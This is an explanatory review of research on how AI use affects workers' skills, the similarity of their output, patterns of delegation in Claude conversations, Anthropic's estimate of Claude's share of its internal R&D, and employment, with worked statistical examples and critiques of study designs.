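Measuring skill loss requires people who already have the skill. The most widely cited evidence of such loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

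In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. In the three months before it arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations (226 of 795). In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 percent in examinations done with the system off (145 of 648). The drop was 6 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it was about as large after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

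These doctors had an average of 28 years of experience, so the AI is unlikely to have kept them from learning the skill. They may have lost some ability or paid less attention on days without the system, or the AI may have had little to do with the result.

#### What the comparison leaves open

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the AI's effect from the effects of other changes at the same time. In this case, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, so the clinics had room for other patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been rushing, and the patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues list this as a possible confounder, and they had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

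With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, down from 28.4 percent before they had any AI. If the AI didn't lower detection while it was on, something else must have lowered it by at least 3 percentage points, so the doctors' reliance on AI can explain at most 3 points of the 6-point drop in examinations without it. Reliance could explain more if doctors had become less careful even with the AI on. Chance could also account for some of the difference, because the gap between 25.3 and 28.4 percent is not statistically significant.

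The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest drops. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Data from similar clinics without AI would have helped. If detection at those clinics had fallen from 28 to 24 percent over the same months, the AI could be responsible for only about 2 of the 6 points. Better still, researchers could randomly choose which clinics get the system first. To separate lost ability from reduced attention, they could also have doctors examine recorded videos, with a bonus for each adenoma found.

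Specialists disagree about the broader pattern. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a different colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results a reassuring signal. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish paper, told Lenharo that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

If the effect is real, it also undermines many comparisons of AI-assisted and unassisted work. Detection with AI was 2.9 points higher than in unassisted examinations from the same months, but 3.1 points lower than the doctors had achieved before the AI was introduced. When people in the human-alone arm already rely on AI, the comparison may overstate how useful the AI is.

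#### When the suggestions stopped

The evidence from customer support is more encouraging. At one company, an AI tool suggested replies to support agents during customer chats. Technical failures occasionally cut off the suggestions, and each outage accidentally tested how the agents performed without them.

When the tool was down, agents handled chats faster than they had before it was introduced. They were barely faster after one month with the tool, but clearly faster after three. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed the tool's suggestions closely in their first month, but not among those who had mostly ignored them.

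This suggests that agents learned from the tool, but outages were rare and weren't random. The estimated time saving was 15 to 25 percent during outages, compared with 10 to 15 percent when the tool was working. It would be odd for the tool to help more when it was broken, so the chats during outages were probably different. The outage data also cover only chat length, and shorter chats may be worse. Managers decided when each agent got the tool, which makes it harder to rule out that the agents were improving anyway.

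People also learn different things from the two tools. A support agent sees a complete reply, decides whether to send it and finds out how the customer reacts. A doctor sees a box on a screen marking where to look, which doesn't show them how to search on their own next time. That might explain why the agents seemed to learn and the doctors seemed to get worse, though nobody has tested the two kinds of tool side by side.

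### What workers believe about their skills

Surveys show that many professionals worry about losing skills. In Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 77 percent of doctors, 70 percent of nurses and 68 percent of patients were concerned about it. EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* puts the figure for doctors at 88 percent, but this includes anyone with "at least mild apprehension".

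None of these people took a test, so the percentages are weak evidence about actual skill. Patients in particular have no direct way of knowing whether their doctors are getting worse. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients*, the survey also defined "deskilling" as an overreliance on AI that decreases skills. Someone who agrees may therefore be worried about overreliance, skills or both.

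In a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, 319 knowledge workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. Shen and Tamkin note that such surveys are observational and may not capture what AI causes. Putting less effort into a task also doesn't mean being less able to do it.

People are sometimes right about their own learning. In the programming experiment, the control group reported learning more than the AI users did, and also scored higher on the quiz. But PsyPost reports that in the Turkish experiment there was a significant mismatch between how much students thought they had learned and how they performed. Surveys are useful for finding out which skills people are worried about, so that researchers can test those first.

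### What seems to protect skill

The best evidence concerns tools that withhold the answer. Bastani and her coauthors randomly assigned students to GPT Base or GPT Tutor, so the difference between those groups can't be due to which students preferred hints. But GPT Tutor differed in at least two ways, since it gave hints and also drew on teachers' input. A study would need four versions, with each feature present or absent, to show which one mattered:

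| | Gives answers | Gives hints |
|---|---|---|
| **No teacher input** | GPT Base | untested |
| **Teacher input** | untested | GPT Tutor |

Other evidence fits the idea that people should do some of the work before the AI does. Most of the instructors in the university trial had students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer, but the trial was too small to compare the 33 types of AI use that instructors came up with. The logic-puzzle study recommends interfaces that delay help or ask for a first attempt. It based this on how participants behaved and did not test those interfaces. In the essay experiment by Contractor and Reyes, gains lasted a week for students who used the AI as a tutor, but those students had chosen to use it that way.

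Liu and colleagues expect such features to help only slightly, because AI makes it tempting for people to hand over their thinking on a large scale. A student who dislikes hints, for example, could open another chatbot and get the answer. A short trial that gives students only one tool can't address this objection. Researchers could let students use any AI outside the sessions, record which ones they use, and still compare the groups as originally assigned.

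Not every skill is worth protecting. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist, told Lenharo that he hopes people will consider which skills they want to keep and which they are willing to outsource. But Liu and colleagues argue that even a task people can hand to a machine, such as fractions, may be a step toward harder ones such as algebra. An investigator can test this by including questions on both the simpler skill and the harder one. If students lose some speed with fractions but do as well at algebra as the controls a year later, the loss may not matter much.

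These randomized studies all lasted far less than a year. Liu and colleagues and Shen and Tamkin tested people immediately, Contractor and Reyes waited a week, and the university trial measured learning over single terms, with few classes repeating the course with AI. The longest exposure in this literature involves a non-AI automated system that a group of accountants had used for more than a decade. Lenharo describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team, which found that when the system was taken away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

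Employers could learn much more with little extra effort, because they often introduce tools in stages anyway. Suppose a company gives a chatbot to 20 randomly chosen teams in January and to its other 20 teams in July. If everyone takes an unassisted test in January, before the first teams start, and again in June, the company can measure both how much skill the chatbot users lost and how much learning they missed after six months. A longer comparison requires some teams to wait longer, which gets harder to justify if the tool raises output in the meantime.

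## Measuring whether people's work becomes more alike

A company that gives a chatbot to only half its teams at first can also check whether those teams' reports are more alike than the other teams'. Suppose 50 analysts ask the chatbot how a client could raise sales, and it suggests a loyalty program to most of them. Most of the analysts then propose one, though without the chatbot they would have made a range of proposals. The AI has replaced their ideas, but nobody can see this without comparing the reports, because each one looks fine by itself and the idea may even be new to its author.

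Homogenization is when different people's work becomes more alike. It relates to idea attribution, the third sense of complementarity, but for a whole group instead of one conversation. The measure suits open-ended work, because on a task with one right answer, similar answers may just mean that more people got it right.

In 2023, Padmakumar and He reported one of the first experiments to find homogenization. Argumentative essays that people wrote with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model, were more alike. In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that stories written with AI-generated ideas got higher creativity ratings but resembled one another more.

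### From a pile of texts to a number

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Randomly assign people to do the same task with or without AI.
2. Turn each text into an embedding.
3. Within each group, compute the similarity of every pair of texts. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones.
4. Average the pairs in each group and subtract one average from the other.
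5. Test whether a difference of that size could be chance.

With three texts per group, the result might look like this:

| Pair | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Texts 1 and 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Texts 1 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Texts 2 and 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| **Average** | **0.35** | **0.55** |

The AI group's texts are more alike by 0.20 (0.55 versus 0.35). A researcher could report this as a 57 percent rise in similarity or as a 31 percent fall in distance (1 minus similarity, which drops from 0.65 to 0.45). Percentages therefore mean little without the raw scores. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) cites an experiment by Chen and Chan in which advertisements became 60 percent more similar when people used AI to ghostwrite them and 32 percent more similar when they used it to review them. The order makes sense, since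 ghostwriting leaves less for the person to do, but readers can't tell from the percentages how alike the ads were.

The pairs aren't independent, which complicates testing the difference. A hundred texts make 4,950 pairs, and one odd text affects 99 of them. An ordinary test that treats each pair as a separate observation will make weak evidence look much stronger than it is. A permutation test avoids this by shuffling the group labels of the texts rather than the pairs, recomputing the difference each time, and counting how often it is at least as large as the real one. In the example, there are only 20 ways to divide six texts into two groups of three. Swapping the two groups doesn't change the size of the difference, so the p-value can't fall below 2/20, or 0.10, and three texts per group are too few to establish even a gap this wide.

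Some researchers instead compare each text with the group's center, the average embedding of all the other texts. The same six texts score about 0.43 without AI and 0.63 with it by this method. The scores are higher because averaging cancels out the quirks of individual texts. They also rise with group size. If every pair has a similarity of 0.35, the score is 0.43 in a group of 3 and 0.59 in a group of 100, so comparisons should use groups of equal size.

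### Wording, structure and ideas

A single similarity score for a whole text combines similarity in wording with similarity in recommendations, so a study of what AI has replaced needs to measure them separately. "We should close the Leeds office" and "We should not close the Leeds office" share nearly all their words but make opposite recommendations, while two reports can make the same recommendation in entirely different words.

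*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) measures the similarity of computer code in two ways. It compares wording with TF-IDF, which counts short sequences of tokens and gives more weight to the distinctive ones, and it compares what the code is meant to do with an embedding designed for that purpose. Burtch checked that the two measures capture different things by building test programs that combined five approaches to a problem with five styles of naming variables. The embedding placed programs with the same approach closer together, while TF-IDF did so for programs with the same naming style. A researcher studying reports could run the same check with a few recommendations, each written in several styles.

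In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) measured how similar the ideas were in essays by 247 writers. The writers had either no AI, one chatbot that gave brief feedback, or two chatbots from different companies with different roles. The researchers had a language model reduce each essay to three to five key points, and embedded those points instead of the essays. They repeatedly sampled 15 essays from each group so that group size would not affect the comparison. The average similarity of the key points was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one chatbot and 0.737 with two.

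The rise in similarity with one chatbot is statistically significant but tiny. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a second chatbot may counteract it, but the direct difference between one chatbot and two is not statistically significant (p = 0.065). The two chatbots also had specialized roles, so any benefit may come from those roles rather than from using two different models.

Structure is harder to capture with embeddings, so Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate it in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* They had GPT-5-mini rewrite each of 1,375 existing student essays under three different instructions, then had GPT-5 score every version on features such as how well its paragraphs connect. A smaller spread of scores indicates homogenization. With the instruction "Please improve this essay", the standard deviation for cohesion fell from 0.47 to 0.22, which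 is a drop of about 78 percent in variance.

Scores for the number of viewpoints in an essay, however, became more spread out under all three instructions. Scores for depth of argument became less spread out when the instruction was a general request to improve or rewrite the essay, but more spread out when it was to strengthen the argument and add rebuttals.

No students used AI in this study, so it measures what a model does to essays when nobody edits or rejects the result. Two essays can also get the same cohesion score without being organized alike. The original essays averaged only 1.6 out of 5 for viewpoints, close to the bottom of the scale, where scores have little room to vary. Some of the apparent diversification may just come from scores rising above that level.

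### Who supplies the idea

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) reports the most direct test of where homogenization comes from. The experiment had 644 writers, about half of them native English speakers. Each wrote four metaphors for unpleasant experiences, such as the messiest room they had ever lived in, in the form "It feels like ___. This is because ___."

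One group worked without AI. A second saw five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o before writing, and could use, change or ignore them. A third had to invent a metaphor first, and then saw five possible explanations for it. Dong and Yakura call the third condition "AI refinement". They measured how close each metaphor, without its explanation, came to the center of all the metaphors written on that topic in that condition:

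| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI supplies metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI supplies explanations only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Metaphors became more alike when the AI supplied them. When people came up with their own and the AI only helped explain them, the metaphors were about as varied as without AI.

The second result is less surprising than it sounds because writers in the refinement group had already written their metaphor when the AI's suggestions appeared, and the AI never changed it. The AI could have made the metaphors more alike only if one round influenced the next. The result supports the practical rule of settling on an idea before opening the chatbot, but it doesn't show that people would keep their ideas if the AI were free to revise them. Dong and Yakura cite work by Qin and colleagues that supports the same rule. In that work,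 people kept more original ideas when they thought alone before using the AI than when they started with it.

The explanations did converge. When Dong and Yakura embedded each metaphor together with its explanation, similarity to the center was higher than without AI, by 0.028 in the group that got metaphors and by 0.046 in the group that got only explanations. They conclude that polishing standardizes how people express ideas but leaves the ideas diverse. However, the AI may have made the ideas more alike too. "This is because" introduces a reason, and a reason is part of the idea, so if the AI gave many writers similar reasons, content converged as well as style. Reducing the explanations to key points, as Kumar and colleagues did with essays, would help separate content from style.

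Without AI, non-native speakers' metaphors were 0.024 further from the center than native speakers' metaphors. The gap was 0.006 when the AI supplied metaphors, but the test of whether the gap shrank was inconclusive (p = 0.28). The center was calculated from both groups combined, so a lower score means that non-native speakers were further from the shared center, not necessarily that they differed more from one another.

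#### Good for the writer, bad for the pool

A separate panel of 351 people rated the metaphors without knowing how the writers had produced them. AI-supplied metaphors raised scores for aptness and quality of explanation by 3 to 4 points out of 100 in both language groups. They also raised scores for novelty and surprise by about 5 points for native speakers, but had no detectable effect on those scores for non-native speakers. A writer who cares only about her own ratings would therefore use the AI's metaphors, but when every writer does so, the metaphors become more alike.

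Dong and Yakura also asked whether AI alone could supply the variety. They gave three language models a description of each participant and had the models write metaphors as that person. Every simulated pool of metaphors was less varied than every human pool, including the one where people had used the AI's metaphors.

Turning up a setting that makes a model's output more random raised diversity. But only GPT-4o mini got past the level where diversity otherwise stopped rising, and by then 14 percent of its words were gibberish. Nonsense, typos and off-topic answers all raise diversity scores based on embeddings. A study that finds more variety in one group should therefore have people check that the extra variety makes sense.

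### Where in the process the person works

In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) started with an arrangement in which the AI does most of the work and a person does one job. They passed stories along a chain of six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. Each contributor saw what the previous one had produced. The AI was GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. They measured a story's diversity as 1 minus its average similarity to the other stories that began from the same prompt under the same arrangement.

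Chains made up entirely of people averaged 0.53, and chains made up entirely of AI averaged 0.19. With a person in one role, the final stories scored:

| The person's role | Human turns per story | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 1 | 0.358 |
| Writing the draft | 1 | 0.278 |
| Reviewing | 2 | 0.214 |
| Revising | 2 | 0.401 |

(The paper's text once gives the 0.401 to reviewing, evidently a misprint.)

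Human reviewers added no detectable diversity, apparently because the AI revisers rarely acted on their comments. Human revisers added the most, and no AI rewrote the story after their final turn. Human revisers also had two turns per story while planners had one, so the comparison isn't quite even.

The contrast between planning and drafting is more informative. Stories with human plans and stories with human drafts were about equally diverse at the draft stage. Two rounds of AI revision then reduced diversity by 0.04 in the stories with human plans and by 0.08 in those with human drafts. In the all-AI chains, revisers mostly paraphrased and added detail, while human revisers more often cut or transformed parts of the plot. An idea that shapes the plot can survive that kind of AI editing better than one expressed only in the phrasing.

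Li and colleagues recommend human planning because it added diversity while keeping creativity ratings near the AI's level. They also conclude that human revision lowers creativity. Stories revised by humans averaged 4.54 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.10 for all-AI chains, but the difference was not statistically significant with about two dozen chains per arrangement.

The measured gap in diversity between human and AI stories is probably too wide as well. The researchers ran the model with low randomness and the same random seed every time, which makes its stories more alike. When they raised the randomness and varied the seed, the AI stories became more diverse but were still less diverse than the human ones at every stage.

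### How big is the effect, and what converges?

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant increase in how similar texts written with AI were in meaning. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an increase of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, the average text written with AI is closer to the others than about 63 percent of texts written without it.

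The effect was larger when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transportation, than when almost any answer would do, as when thinking of uses for a paperclip (Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). Office work looks more like solving defined problems, so the overall average may understate the effect there.

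Burtch doubts that this literature shows ideas converging, because few studies separate ideas from wording. He analyzed 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 machine-learning contests on the website Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. Everyone in a contest works on the same problem, so their programs can be compared.

His simplest example is the random seed, an arbitrary number that lets others reproduce a program's random choices. Programmers have long favored 42, a joking reference to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among submissions that set a seed, the share using 42 grew by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT's release, and he estimates that it grew by about 1.2 points a month afterward. By May 2026, the share had reached 92 percent.

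Wording in general converged too. The average TF-IDF distance between submissions to the same contest had been flat at about 0.78. After ChatGPT's release it fell by 0.0017 a month, or about 0.07 in total by mid-2026. Distance in approach showed no significant change. The same pattern held among contestants who had been active before ChatGPT, so newcomers who rely on AI can't explain it.

The shift in the approach trend was not statistically significant, but its 95 percent interval runs from −0.0021 to 0.0006 a month, so approaches could still have been converging as fast as wording. Burtch also used a program that recognizes AI-written comments to estimate how much of each contest's code came from AI. In contests where that share was 10 percentage points higher, wording was closer by 0.017 and approach by 0.009, a smaller but still statistically significant difference. The safest reading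 is that wording converged more than approach did.

Contestants' code became most alike in its variable names and in how it loaded and plotted data, but their choices of machine-learning algorithm did not become more alike. Burtch argues that this is because contestants specify the algorithm and leave the rest to the AI, which writes it the same way for everyone.

That explanation also fits the metaphor experiment. People who took metaphors from the AI produced similar metaphors, and people who took only explanations produced similar explanations. People's work seems to become more alike in whatever part they delegate. If so, the small average effect combines cases where people delegated the main idea with cases where they delegated only details, and researchers should measure similarity in the part that a particular group is likely to delegate.

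Kaggle may also be an unusually favorable case because its contestants compete for rank and gain from finding an approach nobody else has tried. An employee trying to meet a deadline has less reason to look for one. Researchers can test the effect of such motives by rewarding some participants for originality, as *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) does in a co-writing experiment.

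### After people stop using AI

If people's work remains more alike after they stop using the chatbot, the AI has changed what they come up with alone rather than only supplying text. De Rooij and Biskjaer looked at the few studies that gave people a new creative task after they had worked with AI, and found signs that participants' ideas remained more alike. Dolan reports that the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

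A stronger test would combine the similarity measure with a withdrawal test. Suppose the two groups in the worked example, enlarged to a few hundred people each, return a month later and write about a new topic without AI. If similarity averages 0.40 among the former AI users and 0.35 among the controls, a quarter of the original 0.20 gap remains. The topic has to be new because people who write about the old one may remember the AI's suggestions.

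Controls who use chatbots at home would hide part of the effect, so researchers should ask about that too.

### Why a narrowing habit could still spread

Zhong and colleagues use a mathematical model to ask what happens over many generations if AI helps each person but reduces variety. They compare complement use (taking the AI's suggestions) with substitute use (having it produce most of the work). In the model, each person finds the most skilled person she can observe, whose skill is z_j, and tries to learn from them. Her own new skill is a random draw:

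z_i′ ~ Gumbel(z_j − α, β).

The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Here α is how far a learner most commonly falls short of the person they copy, and β is how widely results vary. Most learners do worse than the person they copy, but a few lucky ones do better, and the next generation learns from them.

AI reduces both numbers, to α(1 − r_α) and β(1 − r_β). Zhong and colleagues assume that substitute use reduces both more than complement use does. One of their simulations has 1,000 people, α = 1 and β = 0.5. Complement use cuts α by 20 percent and β by 5 percent, while substitute use cuts both by half. The properties of the Gumbel distribution then give the following results, measured from the skill of the person being copied:

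| | α | β | Average learner | Best of 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.71 | +2.74 |
| Complement use | 0.8 | 0.475 | −0.53 | +2.76 |
| Substitute use | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.36 | +1.37 |

The average substitute user does best, so others adopt her habit. In the model, person i copies the AI habit of person k with probability

1/(1 + e^(−δ(z_k − z_i))),

where δ is how strongly people respond to differences in skill. With the model's value of δ = 10, an average complement user who meets an average substitute user, 0.17 ahead of her, switches 85 percent of the time.

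But a group advances through its best members, because everyone else learns from them. A group of substitute users gains half as much per generation as a group of complement users. In the simulation, a tenth of each population started out using AI. The population with complement users fell behind at first but overtook the one with substitute users after 18 generations.

Complement use can still prevail if people mostly imitate members of their own group. Substitute use then spreads into groups of complement users slowly enough that they have time to outperform other groups, which copy them. In one set of simulations, this happened only when more than about 90 percent of encounters were within the group.

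#### What the assumptions decide

The victory of substitute use among individuals follows almost directly from two assumptions, that it raises the average most and that people copy whoever is currently doing better. The long-run advantage of complement use depends on the numbers. With subscripts S and C for substitute and complement use, it holds when

(r_βS − r_βC)/(r_αS − r_αC) > α/(β(0.577 + ln N)),

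where N is the number of learners. The left side compares the extra variety that substitute use destroys with the extra accuracy it provides. In the example it is 0.45/0.30 = 1.5, far above the right side, 0.27. If substitute use cut β by only 10 percent, the left side would be 0.17, and substitute use would be better for the group too.

Nobody has measured these reductions, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the model lacks strong empirical support. The values they use also change from one simulation to another. In the text for one group simulation, both kinds of use have the same accuracy gain. This contradicts the model's assumption and may be a misprint.

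The role of group boundaries is more of a discovery, because it comes from running the model and is hard to see from the equations alone. It still depends on everything above, and on the assumption that AI doesn't speed up learning enough to make up for the lost variety.

Evidence of homogenization can't fill this gap by itself, because the model's β is variation in skill and the experiments measured variation in meaning. A hundred very different stories can all be equally good. The ratings in the metaphor experiment are more relevant. Among native speakers, access to the AI's metaphors raised novelty and surprise by 7.5 points at the 10th percentile and 4.5 points at the 90th. The spread shrank, as the model assumes, but the better metaphors also improved. In the model, progress depends on the best of a thousand attempts, and testing that would take a much larger experiment comparing the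 best work produced with and without AI.

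## Classifying AI use across workplaces and linking it to jobs

The model by Zhong and colleagues includes two habits of AI use, complement use and substitute use, but no data on how common each is. AI companies have such data in their chat logs. A researcher can use a language model to classify each conversation by whether the user mostly worked with the AI or handed it the job.

Giving each conversation one label is coarser than coding every turn, but it is practical for hundreds of thousands of conversations. Like those two habits, the label describes who did most of the work and does not measure complementarity in any of the four senses. Employment figures come closer to measuring the first sense, marginal value, because employers hire when another person's work is worth the wage.

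### How a conversation gets its label

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic (2026) produces its basic measures by asking Claude set questions about anonymized transcripts. The index sorts conversations into five patterns:

| Pattern | What the user does | Anthropic's group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task with little further input | Automation |
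| Feedback loop | Hands over a task, then asks for fixes | Automation |
| Task iteration | Develops the work together with Claude | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks Claude to check the user's own work | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for explanations | Augmentation |

"Augmentation" here has a different meaning from the one used so far. On the index's website, Anthropic uses clearer terms for the two groups, describing them as collaborating with Claude and delegating to it.

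What counts as delegation is debatable. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) gives "edit this email" followed by "make it more casual" as an example of a feedback loop, which it counts as delegation, but another coder might see the same exchange as a person refining a draft.

### A quarter of a million conversations

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, applied a different scheme to a random sample of 249,834 Claude.ai website conversations from two weeks in April and May 2026. The Stanford researchers never saw the conversations. Anthropic ran their questions through Clio, its tool for studying chats privately, and gave them only the size and description of each group of similar conversations and the distribution of labels within it. They could learn that the AI did most of the work in 58.7 percent of conversations about slide decks, but they couldn't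 read the conversations to check the labels.

For the central question, they used the human agency scale, which has five levels:

| Level | Name | What the classifier had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | AI alone | The AI handles the task entirely by itself |
| H2 | Minimal human input | The AI needs a little human input to do its best |
| H3 | Equal partnership | The two are equal partners and outperform either alone |
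| H4 | Human leads, AI assists | The AI requires human input to complete the task |
| H5 | Human control | The AI cannot function without continuous human involvement |

H4 accounted for 72 percent of conversations, and H1 and H2 together for 18 percent. Shao and colleagues count H3 to H5 as augmentation, for a total of about 82 percent. Only a few months earlier, the Economic Index reported 53 percent collaboration on the same website. A gap that large is much more likely to come from different definitions than from a change in how people work.

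The wording of H4 probably explains much of it. A chatbot nearly always needs something from the user, if only the facts of the case. Just 4.9 percent of conversations about personal medical guidance fell into H1 or H2, presumably because people have to describe their symptoms and answer questions. But the medical knowledge comes from the AI, so "human leads" is an odd description of their contributions. H3 requires the classifier to judge whether the pair outperformed both partners, but no transcript shows how well the person and the AI each score alone.

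#### Ten conversations are not enough

To check the labels, Shao and colleagues hand-coded ten conversations from the public WildChat collection for each question and compared their answers with those of a small Claude model. Agreement started at 56 percent, and they rewrote the instructions until the model got all ten right.

A classifier that is right 74 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of classifying all ten conversations correctly. The chance was higher here because the researchers had adjusted the instructions to fit those same ten conversations. They expect some misclassifications, but the check can't reliably estimate how many. A better check would use a few hundred new conversations, each labeled independently by two people.

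With such a check, researchers can also correct the headline figure. Let t be the true share of delegated conversations, c the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of collaborative conversations that it wrongly labels as delegated. Then

observed share = t × c + (1 − t) × f,

and so t = (observed share − f)/(c − f). Suppose the classifier reports 37.5 percent delegation, catches 90 percent of the real cases and mislabels 15 percent of the others. The true share is (0.375 − 0.15)/(0.90 − 0.15), or 30 percent. A larger sample would not remove this bias.

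The paper's percentages also have different bases. Its abstract reports that the AI actively taught in 67 percent of conversations, but this counts only the 175,000 that the classifier labeled as attempts to learn something. Across all conversations, the figure is 47 percent. Measuring how much users learned would require a withdrawal test.

### Has delegation increased since 2025?

On Claude.ai, the balance has barely moved:

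| Data from | Collaboration | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| First index, early 2025 | 57% | 43% |
| Later 2025 report | | about 50% |
| November 2025 | 52% | |
| February 2026 | 53% | |

The first row comes from an online summary of Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), *Anthropic Economic Index Report*, and the second from Anthropic's own report. The last two rows come from the trade publication PPC Land.

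Businesses can also connect their software directly to Claude through an API, without a chat window. In the later 2025 report, 77 percent of this business use was automation. The March report by Anthropic (2026) then recorded a sharp fall in that share. It would be surprising if companies had started collaborating more with Claude, and PPC Land instead attributes the fall to how workflows are classified. Coding agents were a growing part of this traffic, and they split one job into many small requests that are each labeled separately.

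The newest report, from June 2026, gives no updated overall split in its main text. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because more of the work now goes to agents. Anthropic also rates Claude's freedom to make decisions from 1 to 5. The average is 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, its coding agent, than in chat and Cowork, its agent for other office work. About two-thirds of that difference comes from people delegating more on the same kind of task. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained one human prompt.

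A steady share of delegated tasks in chat can therefore hide a shift toward delegation, so tracking this trend requires following tasks across products. Suppose people do 100 tasks in chat and delegate 50 of them. Then 20 tasks, half of them delegated, move to an agent that does all 20 with little input. The delegated share in chat is still 50 percent (40 of 80), but across both products people now delegate 60 of the 100 tasks.

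### A company rates its own research

Anthropic has also estimated that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing such figures so that outsiders can track how much AI is doing to build its own successors.

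IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains what Anthropic meant by saying that Claude led 26 percent of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic used a scale proposed by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no human involvement). Claude leads at level 4, where it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise. None of the work reached level 5, but over 90 percent was at least at the level of collaboration.

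Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and separate Claude models assigned the levels, so Anthropic's models both gathered the evidence and rated their own contribution. They may also have missed thinking that nobody wrote down. If engineers and outside raters scored a random sample of a few hundred tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, the results would show how far to trust the figure.

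The jump from 1 to 26 percent is also hard to interpret because a small change can move many tasks past a threshold. If Claude's part in a group of similar tasks rises from 70 to 80 percent and the cutoff is 75, Claude goes from "leading" none of them to "leading" all of them. The share of tasks can also differ from the share of hours. If 26 tasks take a person an hour each and the other 74 take five hours each, the 26 make up only 7 percent of the hours.

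### When AI takes over 40 percent of the tasks

Even a perfect measure of this kind wouldn't show how many people a company needs. Suppose a firm sells 100 market reports a week. Each takes ten hours of work, so the firm employs 25 people for 40 hours each. AI then takes over 40 percent of the tasks, leaving six hours of human work per report.

If clients still want 100 reports, 15 people are enough. But reports are now cheaper to produce, and clients may buy more of them. Suppose the AI costs almost nothing, wages are the firm's only other cost, and competition forces it to pass on the whole saving, so the price falls by 40 percent. Economists describe the response of buyers with the price elasticity of demand, ε. In the simplest version, sales are multiplied by 0.6^(−ε), which gives

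workers needed = 25 × 0.6 × 0.6^(−ε) = 25 × 0.6^(1 − ε).

| How buyers respond | ε | Reports per week | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 100 | 15 |
| Weakly | 0.5 | 129 | 19 |
| In proportion | 1 | 167 | 25 |
| Strongly | 2 | 278 | 42 |

The log would be the same in all four rows, with 40 percent of each report's tasks delegated. Employment falls when ε is below 1 and rises when it is above 1. If the firm passes on only half the saving, the price falls by 20 percent and employment rises only if ε is above about 2.3.

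A particular worker's prospects depend on what the remaining 60 percent of the work is worth, as well as on the number of jobs. If the six hours left are client interviews, which take years to learn to do well, an experienced analyst's hour now yields a sixth of a report instead of a tenth, and the firm has reason to compete for her. If the AI instead took over the analysis and left her to track down documents, someone with far less training could do the remaining work. The firm might then employ 42 people but not want to employ her at her old wage.

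### What has happened to jobs so far

Anthropic's own workforce largely resembles the bottom row of the table. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, the agents that employees directed worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Output per person rose, including code written and sales closed. Human attention became the bottleneck, and even nontechnical staff would need half their week to read everything their agents produced. Hiring managers put more weight on judgment and autonomy and less on technical knowledge.

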